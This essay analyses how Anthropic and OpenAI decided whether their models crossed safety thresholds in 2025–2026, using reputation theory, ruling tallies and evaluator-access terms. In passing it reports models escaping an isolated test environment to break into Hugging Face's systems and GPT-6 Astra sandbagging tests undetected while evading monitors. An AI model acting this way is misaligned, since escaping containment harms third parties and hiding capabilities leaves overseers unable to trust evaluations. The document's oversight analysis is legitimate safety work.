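The 9 November statement comes from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. It is consistent with the next day's filing because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's rate of progress. Anthropic told investors that it had reached this conclusion because of its overall pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not because of anything its current models had shown.

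The timing could look suspicious. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published its estimate, when outsiders could already see that progress had probably doubled. By relying on expected progress, Anthropic also avoided saying that any existing model had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in its filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Because Anthropic had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, readers couldn't judge whether it should have reached the same conclusion months earlier.

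But three days before METR's report came out, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. It also admitted that it had recognised an earlier acceleration too late, which nobody outside could easily have proved. It used the word "expect" as the policy seems to intend. A company looking for the most convenient answer could have pointed to the range of 1.1 to 2.9 and kept saying that the evidence was unclear.

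The filing is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary announcement would have been. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a document, so admitting the risk also protected Anthropic. Zinner found no separate announcement of the ruling in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What followed from the ruling

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. In April it had announced that it had launched its ambitious security projects, which are part of the work its policy calls for at this threshold. The policy also requires Anthropic to use AI to search the records of its AI development for problems, and to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

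Anthropic had fairly little to lose by admitting that it had met the threshold, because the policy doesn't make a pause automatic. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would decide if much more depended on the answer.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether outside review becomes compulsory when the company has met the threshold only because of what it expects of future models. Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If it decides in that report that none of the models covered has crossed the threshold, as it did for Mythos 5.2, it could argue that outside review is still optional.

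## Precautionary decisions and disputes over wording

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied burdensome safeguards to models that might not have needed them. These precautionary decisions count against the suspicion that AI developers read unclear evidence in their own favour, though how strongly depends on how much each one burdened the company. They also leave open whether the model crossed the threshold, which makes it hard to say what else the company must then do.

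### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. Its earlier models had only ASL-2 protections. Anthropic trained those models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded against opportunistic attempts to steal their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 adds stronger barriers to misuse, and enough security to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

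Anthropic announced ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 unless the company had found a model far enough below the threshold, so inconclusive evidence led to more safeguards. Anthropic could have avoided them only by asserting that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, which is harder to defend than admitting uncertainty.

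Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also begun preparing the protections early, when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but the company expected later models to come closer to the threshold. It had therefore done part of the work before it had to judge Opus 4. If it had built nothing, the same doubtful evidence might have meant holding back a finished model, and the company would have been much more tempted to explain the evidence away. Early preparation makes a strict ruling more likely, but for the same reason the ruling is weaker evidence of how the company would behave under pressure.

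Calling the decision precautionary may also have benefited Anthropic. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment. One reader accepted that Anthropic had changed the commitment, but quoted its caveat that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold, and asked whether this meant that the company had not "technically" broken the original commitment. The same question applies to any promise that takes effect when a model reaches a threshold, because a company that only treats the model as if it had reached the threshold can argue that the promise never came into force.

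### OpenAI's "High" ratings in biology

OpenAI rates its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in any of them must have safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology, and has since treated its recent models as High.

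OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the evidence for one such ruling. OpenAI ran four tests of the practical laboratory skills a novice would need and compared the scores with experts' scores.

| What the test covers | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 56% | 63% | 31% |
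| Errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse many dangerous questions in biology, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The company therefore counted every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on Astra's knowledge. This put Astra above the threshold in three tests out of four. The raw scores would have put it above the threshold in only two, and OpenAI could have called the evidence evenly split. OpenAI also thought that two of the tests might have become too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies might eventually overturn the ruling. A company that wanted a lenient ruling could have used any of these doubts to justify one.

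However, the strict answer was cheap. OpenAI already had High safeguards for its earlier models, so it only had to keep them.

On the same day, OpenAI ruled that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. It had just replaced most of its tests for the Critical biology threshold, and wrote that setting the pass marks for three of the new ones was "difficult". It chose those marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra missed all four marks in use. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. On predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells, its best score was 0.45 against a mark of 0.75. Slightly lower marks would have led to the same ruling.

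One test of AI self-improvement used 41 bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, below the company's indicative threshold for High. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because it draws on the company's private research.

Low scores are also becoming weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. OpenAI stressed that it had largely seen such evasion only when it told the model to try. Even so, a developer that cites a low score to rule out a capability now has to explain why it believes the model was trying to do well.

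### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but warned that it expected models to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in this area, although it wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's safeguards included automated monitoring and a trusted-access scheme, which reserves advanced cyber capabilities for approved users.

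Within days, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported the dispute on 10 February. Besides protections against misuse, the framework describes safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that a High cyber rating required these safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. If so, the company may also have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bars them from making misleading statements about doing so.

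OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had used the safety report released with the model to try to clarify the passage. On its reading, a High cyber rating alone did not require the extra safeguards.

OpenAI published the clarification with the model, so it did not invent this reading in response to the accusation. But by then it knew which model the passage would apply to and which reading would spare it further work. The clarification would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company could not have known whom it would favour. Even a sincere reader with a stake in the answer might well settle on the convenient meaning, like the participants in the laboratory experiments who judged ambiguous facts in their own favour.

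The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had treated the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. Companies will have a reason to avoid precautionary ratings if critics take each one as an admission that every duty attached to the rating applies. But if a precautionary rating brings no fixed duties, a company can take credit for its caution and then choose which safeguards to accept. OpenAI could have prevented this by stating in the framework which duties follow when it treats a model as High without having established that it is.

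### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI ruled that Astra had met the threshold.

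Its strongest evidence came from expert-led trials against real software. Internal experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version lacked some normal protections. They asked it to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The benchmark results were less reliable. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another that it remembered.

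OpenAI had evidence it could have used to justify a more lenient ruling. The outside security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. But a company looking for an excuse could have cited Irregular's results, or argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

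### What the Critical rating cost

A Critical rating is meant to halt development, but much of the interruption to work on Astra came before the formal ruling and resulted from a security incident. During an internal test, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face and that they were running with reduced safeguards. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical ruling.

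By the time OpenAI made that ruling, it had already strengthened its controls and resumed its largest paused run. A company could use this order of events to delay a burdensome finding until the burden was small. The August announcement makes it less likely that OpenAI did this. OpenAI told the public that it could not yet rule out Critical, and it immediately began restricting work on Astra. After that, it could not have quietly decided that the model was below the threshold.

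The company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, encrypted saved copies and required alignment tests before staff could use the model widely. It also added monitoring that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring used significant computing power and would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

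Customers also faced tight limits on security work, but most of these limits were not new. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a sample exploit with its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent for customers in Daybreak Blue, a scheme for security defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, completed 5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards.

The ruling was clearly against OpenAI's immediate interest, though less so than a long halt would have been. OpenAI had just suffered a public security failure, so underestimating the next model would have been unusually risky. A Critical rating also advertises a model's power to customers who want to test their own defences. OpenAI's leaders decided for themselves that the new safeguards were good enough for release. Once a company has ruled that a model crossed a threshold, its judgment of the safeguards affects what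 it can sell more than the ruling does.

### The British government's test

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, provided the main outside check. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no weakness planted for a model to find. The institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

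| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is just as informative, because OpenAI had exempted that model from the Critical safeguards. If a company rated its models too leniently, one it placed below the threshold might also be able to break into the network. The test showed no sign of such leniency, although it covers only one kind of attack.

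Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of the result. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team monitored the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards was appropriate for a test of capability. The other two limits matter more, because OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets, and a network with defenders on duty would have been harder to attack.

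The institute also checked the two models at different stages. It published its results for GPT-6 Astra about three months after OpenAI released the model. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched that model later in the month with a Critical rating.

### The decisions compared

In the table below, a ruling is strict if the company applied safeguards or restrictions that it had some basis for avoiding, and lenient if the company avoided them. A lenient ruling may still have been correct.

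| Date | Decision | Direction | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Strict | Stronger security and misuse barriers, partly built in advance |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Strict | Monitoring and restricted access |
| February 2026 | OpenAI decides that this rating does not require extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model | Disputed | Avoided those safeguards, but faced a public accusation |
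| February to November 2026 | Anthropic rules on its AI research threshold three times | Lenient twice, then strict | Little until November, then security work and reports but no automatic pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra | Strict | Paused internal work that did not meet new controls |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Strict | Weeks of delay, costly monitoring and some interrupted work for customers |
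| September 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology | Strict | Small, since the safeguards already existed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rules GPT-6 Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement | Lenient | Avoided further safeguards |
| November 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Strict | Had to maintain safeguards for a Critical model |

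## Does discretion at the threshold give developers cover?

Freese (2026), in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, points out that the same company defines the threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, bears the losses from stopping and decides what happens next. Freese thinks this may work well while safety and profit favor the same decision, but doubts it will when keeping the promise means delaying a product or losing a lead. Reputation theory gives a more exact reason for that doubt. The argument below is inferred from the theory, and Freese doesn't make it in this form.

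1. Ruling that a model has crossed a threshold can be expensive for the developer.
2. Outsiders see only a noisy sign of whether a ruling was honest.
3. They therefore punish a lenient ruling only a little.
4. A developer that keeps its promises only when doing so pays will therefore rule leniently when the stakes are high.

### What a crossing costs

Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic would then have had to pause or slow down alone. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or nearly pausing.

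A long pause would also be hard to afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic is relying on rapid growth. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said that the pause had hurt it competitively.

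But many crossings cost much less than this. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Its November ruling on AI research may even have pleased some investors, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to profit from AI that improves AI. The claim about cost is therefore strongest for thresholds that require a halt, such as OpenAI's Critical level.

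### What outsiders can see, and whom they punish

Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Even a numerical estimate may not help much. Mowshowitz reports that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 in roughly six weeks, and that the last increase came from adding unreleased models. A reader who saw only the earlier figures couldn't tell whether the developer had ruled on the threshold carefully or had chosen the ruling that suited it.

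Outside reviewers can reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports each came out two to three months after the report. In the first review, METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion. Because a lenient process can reach the right answer, a well-informed reviewer may fault a ruling without finding a breach. Cybersecurity is easier to judge, because a government institute can build a network and see whether a model breaks in.

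It is harder to tell how heavily observers punish a lenient ruling. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the public version of the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That version left out how close the estimated speed-up was to two. Observers had reacted much worse in February, when Anthropic openly removed its pause commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, and found that almost all mainstream coverage described a retreat.

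Anthropic seems to have suffered more for publicly dropping its pause commitment than for an estimate that few could check. But the comparison is weak evidence, because dropping the commitment was a much bigger step than understating a number, and harsh commentary is not the same as lost sales or staff.

Punishment can also be weak even without noise. In the promise game, a breach hurts the customer who can withdraw her trust. Someone who buys a coding assistant gets the same product however the developer ruled on a biological weapons threshold, and the harm from a bad ruling would fall mostly on other people. By inference, a developer might lose few customers even after a proven breach. The penalty would have to come from regulators, investors, employees or customers who care about the promise itself.

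### Would a developer use the cover?

Suppose a lenient ruling raises the chance of later exposure by ten percentage points, and exposure would cost the developer $20 billion. The expected penalty is then $2 billion. A developer that complies only when safeguards cost less than the expected penalty will rule strictly if they cost $1 billion and leniently if they cost $5 billion. Since the same developer would make both rulings, its good conduct when safeguards are cheap doesn't show how it will act when they are expensive.

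Karnofsky confirms that the temptation existed, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but denies in the same passage that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, though it also supported Karnofsky's case for changing the policy. The denial is weaker evidence, because someone whose judgment had shifted towards the convenient answer would sincerely say the same.

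The argument doesn't show that any particular developer complies only when it benefits from doing so. Karnofsky separates companies where many people genuinely want to reduce risk from companies that made commitments in order to look good, and expects the second group to abandon a commitment once it clearly starts to constrain them. This is close to the distinction between committed and normal firms, except that Karnofsky doesn't think even a well-meaning company should keep every promise. Its staff might break one because they believe it has become harmful, and outsiders would struggle to tell that reason from a self-serving one.

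### Objections

Much of the ambiguity is real, and it troubled even METR, which had far better access than the public. This counters the charge that developers invented the uncertainty, but real ambiguity still gives them cover, because it excuses a convenient ruling at least as well as deliberate ambiguity does. Developers also wrote some of the ambiguity into their policies. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who defends the new policy and whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through".

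Karnofsky's defence of flexible wording is a better reply. He accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may then follow its letter and ignore its purpose. If that is right, the discretion a company needs to correct mistakes will also give it some cover, and the question is how much discretion it needs.

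Observers might also treat vagueness as bad news. If they assumed the worst whenever a developer withheld evidence, a developer with reassuring evidence would publish it quickly. Some critics already do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies that promise an expensive safety measure later "renege as soon as the bill comes due", though Yudkowsky could recall one partial exception.

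However, distrust on that scale doesn't deter a lenient ruling. A developer rules honestly because it expects better treatment after a good sign than after a bad one. If observers expect everyone to renege, an honest ruling brings no better treatment. Scepticism has to be selective to work, as when METR objected to the phrase "less than two" but agreed that the risk was low. Observers also can't treat every redaction as an admission, because some details could help rivals.

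Anthropic's employees see much more than the public does, and Williams and Freund note that employees can report possible violations anonymously. They can also leave, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic in Mowshowitz's account, argues that Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people who worry about safety, which would make their departure a serious loss. Karnofsky describes a milder everyday effect. When someone proposes to loosen a safeguard against misuse, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published update.

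But employees share in the company's gains, so their judgment may be biased in the same way. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He adds that some of the senior ones are now worth tens of millions of dollars or more. What staff know can also stay inside the company for a long time. According to Thomas, much of the staff had access to early discussion of something like the February revision by January 2025, more than a year before the announcement.

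Precautionary rulings are evidence against the argument only if the safeguards they required were expensive. Suppose observers think a developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, meaning that it complies only when it benefits. If both kinds would always accept a cheap safeguard, ten rulings in a row that require one don't change those odds. If a committed developer would always accept an expensive safeguard but an opportunistic one would do so only a quarter of the time, a single ruling that requires one raises the probability that the developer is committed to 80 per cent.

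OpenAI's restrictions on Astra come closest to the kind of action that requires a sacrifice. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. These decisions lost the companies time in a race. But carrying on as before would have looked reckless at the time, so a company without much commitment might have made the same decisions.

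Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pause commitment is the evidence that fits the argument worst. A company with good cover could have left the promise in place and kept judging its models to be below the threshold. It could also have used its escape clause, which Williams and Freund think would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Instead, Anthropic announced the change and faced criticism. Mowshowitz thinks it broke important promises but says that admitting this early showed more integrity than breaking them silently later would have.

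Anthropic revised its promise openly rather than breaching it deniably, which suggests that the argument is wrong, at least in this case, about how burdensome promises fail. But the promise still failed, since Anthropic escaped it before it became binding, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, worried that without a clear tripwire the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. If he is right, an open revision could make later leniency harder to see.

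Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the company's changes to its thresholds, redactions and review rules, but not all rewriting is this open. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review which found that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". A quiet change of wording falls between an honest revision and a deniable breach, because anyone can find it but few people look.

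### Where the reputation models fit

The models describe the incentive at a single decision well, but their assumptions about the longer relationship suit AI developers less well.

A developer can build a reputation for keeping a promise only if observers think it might be committed to that promise. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like Anthropic's. If observers agree with him, a developer can't build a reputation for pausing, and the theorems in which a firm gains by imitating a committed type don't apply. The same observers might still believe that a developer is committed to less demanding safeguards. One can infer that a developer has a separate reputation for each level of sacrifice, and that a good record at one level carries over only partly to the next.

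Changes of leadership could keep observers uncertain indefinitely, but only if nobody notices them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company through a special class of share until enough of them leave, and then its Long-Term Benefit Trust to take over. Outsiders would see that handover and could start judging the Trust on its own record. A gradual change in the founders' priorities, perhaps after the company sells shares to the public, would be closer to the unseen replacement in the reputation models.

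Many of a developer's observers, such as evaluators, governments and critics, are long-lived, keep records and compare each ruling with the last. That alone doesn't stop a reputation from fading, because the fading result also applies to a single patient observer. But a government can change the rules of the game, whereas customers in the basic game can only trust or distrust the firm.

The largest mismatch is in the consequences of a breach. A customer who gets a bad meal can warn the next customer. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI's effect on research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If a wrong ruling at that stage caused a catastrophe, observers would learn the developer's type too late to act on it, so the guarantee that they eventually learn it would be worth very little.

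Developers also have a reason to be careful that the promise game leaves out, since their own leaders and staff would suffer in a catastrophe. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to act if a model is obviously risky, even when it is technically below a threshold, and to change or ignore a threshold that a model has crossed in a way that seems harmless. On that view, developers follow their own judgment of the danger, and the written promise affects them mainly where it agrees with that judgment. They might still be wrong about which crossings are harmless.

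### Why fading does not predict the next ruling

The fading theorem might seem to imply that a developer will eventually abuse its discretion at some important threshold. It doesn't, for several reasons.

It concerns only normal firms, and it can't tell observers whether the developer they face is one.

Even for a normal firm, a reputation may fade too slowly to matter. Anthropic and OpenAI made about a dozen known rulings between them in the eighteen months to November 2026, or about four a year each. With the noisiest signals in the earlier example, a firm that always cheated took about 103 periods to fall from 99 per cent trust to even odds, which is more than 25 years at four decisions a year. A developer might reach all its most dangerous thresholds long before then.

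A normal firm's breaches may be rare, and the proof does not show that they occur at the decisions that matter most. The proof also assumes that the same game repeats with the same payoffs, but an AI developer faces a new threshold with new costs each time.

Comparing the gain from a breach with the expected penalty would predict whether a developer breaches at a particular threshold, without any theorem about the long run. A developer that complies only out of self-interest will avoid the safeguards if they cost more than it expects to lose by avoiding them, even if its reputation is excellent. It will comply even with a poor reputation if it still has more to lose than the safeguards cost.

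### Counting strict and lenient rulings

The one-sidedness test covers the twelve known rulings by Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven were strict, four were lenient, and the other was OpenAI's disputed reading of its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if that one counts as lenient, only five of the twelve favored the developers.

These twelve decisions are not good evidence against a strong bias, because they were not all independent, burdensome to the developer and evenly balanced. If they had been, a developer that ruled leniently in three out of four close calls would have produced so few lenient rulings only about one time in seventy. But OpenAI's August warning and its September ruling concerned the same model, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rating followed from its predecessor's. The High rating in biology imposed almost no burden. Developers also have good reason to announce a strict ruling, while a close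 call that they settled in their own favour may never become public.

In AI research, the area outsiders can check least, three of the four close calls were ruled leniently, if OpenAI's ruling on self-improvement counts as a close call. If each ruling were equally likely to go either way, at least three of four would be lenient nearly a third of the time.

Twelve rulings would also be too few to reveal most biases, even if they were independent. At least ten would have to be lenient for luck to be an unlikely explanation, by the usual standard of less than one chance in twenty. A developer that favoured itself in three out of four close calls would reach ten lenient rulings only 39 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that bias would require about 23 close calls, ideally all from one developer under one set of rules.

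The test also fits capability thresholds poorly because AI capabilities mostly rise, whereas companies' profits can go up or down. An honest developer will therefore rule "not yet" several times and then "yes", as Anthropic did in 2026. A better test, again by inference, would measure how late each "yes" came. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, so the delay could have been anything from zero to almost four months. Several late rulings and no early ones would be hard to attribute to honest uncertainty, but so far there is only one case to measure.

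## What makes a threshold decision harder to excuse

Counting rulings could take years to expose a biased developer. To get honest rulings sooner, outsiders have to change what the developer stands to lose by being lenient. In the promise game, a firm keeps its promise only if its gain from a breach is at most (p − q)L, where L is the loss that follows a bad signal. Outsiders can widen the gap p − q with better evidence or raise L with heavier penalties. They can also take the decision away from the developer, which bears the consequences of the ruling.

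In the earlier example, a lenient ruling made a $20 billion penalty ten percentage points more likely, which was enough to deter leniency only if the safeguards cost less than $2 billion. If an outside evaluator raised that increase to 40 points, the same penalty would deter leniency as long as the safeguards cost less than $8 billion.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Late tests are also poorly suited to threshold decisions, because a Critical rating at OpenAI is supposed to restrict a model while the company is still building it.

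Evaluators also needed permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints contract terms that required testers to get the company's written approval. The contract was confidential. OpenAI's stated purpose was to protect secrets and check facts, but when no report appeared, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked one or nobody had written one. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

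Both companies loosened these terms in the autumn of 2026 by letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI followed a month later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists the terms for three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
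|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
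| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The details on Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow OpenAI to ask its assessors to delay publication.

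OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a ruling was too lenient is unlikely to contact Apollo if OpenAI will be notified first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

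None of the four groups has the job of checking a threshold decision. Apollo is looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers, METR for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce for weaknesses in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Any of them might find evidence that matters to such a decision, such as signs that a model hides its abilities. But Transluce could not publish such a finding while the model is still internal, which is when a Critical rating can matter most. Its full findings will still go to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

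The most useful new term may be the right to disclose what is missing. All three groups in the table can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. A company can still hide evidence, but it is now harder to do so without readers finding out.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could speed up other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, so a second refusal would be harder to justify on commercial grounds.

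### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR's own record is the best evidence that access works. It found fault with both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and published its objections. Access had also made a difference before publication in an earlier case, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's draft report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's questions led to new evidence, and both the draft and the review went through several revisions.

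Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic could also withdraw any authority METR has over it.

Money is a smaller problem in METR's case. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. An unpaid evaluator still needs access to publish anything, though, and may soften a finding to be invited back. METR's unflattering reviews suggest that this hasn't happened. But none of them forced Anthropic to stop work on a model, so they are little evidence of what either organisation would do if one did.

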